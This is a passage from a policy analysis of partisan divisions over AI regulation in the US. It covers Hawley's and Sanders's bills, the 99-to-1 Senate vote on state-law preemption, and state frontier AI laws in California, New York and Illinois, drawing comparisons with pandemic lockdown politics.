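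Hawley's "populist push" against AI has caused Trump trouble in the Senate and exposed a split among Republicans, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. When Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, DeSantis objected that such an order could not override laws passed by a state's legislature.

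These politicians' positions on AI are consistent with their views of the pandemic. They had fought rules on ordinary people, whereas most proposed AI rules would bind companies. DeSantis and Abbott also restricted companies during the pandemic by barring them from demanding proof of vaccination. A voter who agreed with them then could easily support limits on AI companies now.

This support may not extend to an AI pause. DeSantis's proposals dealt mainly with children's use of chatbots and the local costs of data centres, and Abbott's remark criticised companies but did not propose restricting them. Hawley's bill comes closest to a serious restriction on frontier AI. These six are also famous people with strong opinions, so their views are not evidence of how often ordinary opponents of lockdowns want limits on AI.

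Democrats are divided too. Moderates rejected Sanders's data centre bill, and Maria Cantwell, a senior Democratic senator, signalled in the spring that she was open to the White House's plan for AI legislation (Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*). Leading the Future supported some Democrats. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, was one of the ten candidates who lost after Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed them. Few Democratic voters in 2020 would have heard their party's senators attack a lockdown as harshly as those moderates attacked the bill.

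### What both parties will vote for

Politicians can agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing on a law. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt data centre construction and restrict exports of AI chips, to make it harder for the same work to move abroad. Hawley was sympathetic, but Leicht points out that Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, used none of Sanders's language in her own AI proposal around the same time. In September, Sanders moved further from the centre with his plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

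The main frontier AI bills are less drastic, but their backers are still mostly Democrats. Democrats lead the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the AI Kill Switch Act has one sponsor from each party. Hawley wrote his 2025 bill on testing with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Even strong measures can therefore attract a Republican, but passing a law would require many more supporters.

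The parties have found it easier to agree on what to block than on what to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Leicht thinks the coalition against such bans held together because its members did not have to choose an alternative. Some conservatives wanted to protect children, some liberals wanted to protect workers, and almost all of them could oppose a ban. The agreement was also weaker than the vote suggested. By June 2026, members of both parties had produced a draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

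States have gone further than Congress, but the three with the most important frontier AI laws all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed them:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
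- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

Republicans did not always oppose these laws. The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1, with most Republicans in favour. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The vote shows that Republicans can support transparency requirements, but it is weak evidence of how they would vote on an AI pause, because none of the three laws would halt training, require a licence to release a model, or impose duties on the public.

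Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but they will need Republican votes for most bills in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything that passes. A federal law restricting frontier AI before 2029 would therefore almost certainly need support from leading Republicans. That makes such a law less likely to pass, but their support would help protect it if it did. In the seven-country lockdown experiment, people supported plans from a coalition of both sides almost as much as plans from their own side.

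Democratic states could act sooner by passing stricter laws of their own. Because these laws would not need Republican votes, Republican leaders elsewhere could campaign against them as Democratic overreach, as many did with the longer lockdowns in California and New York.
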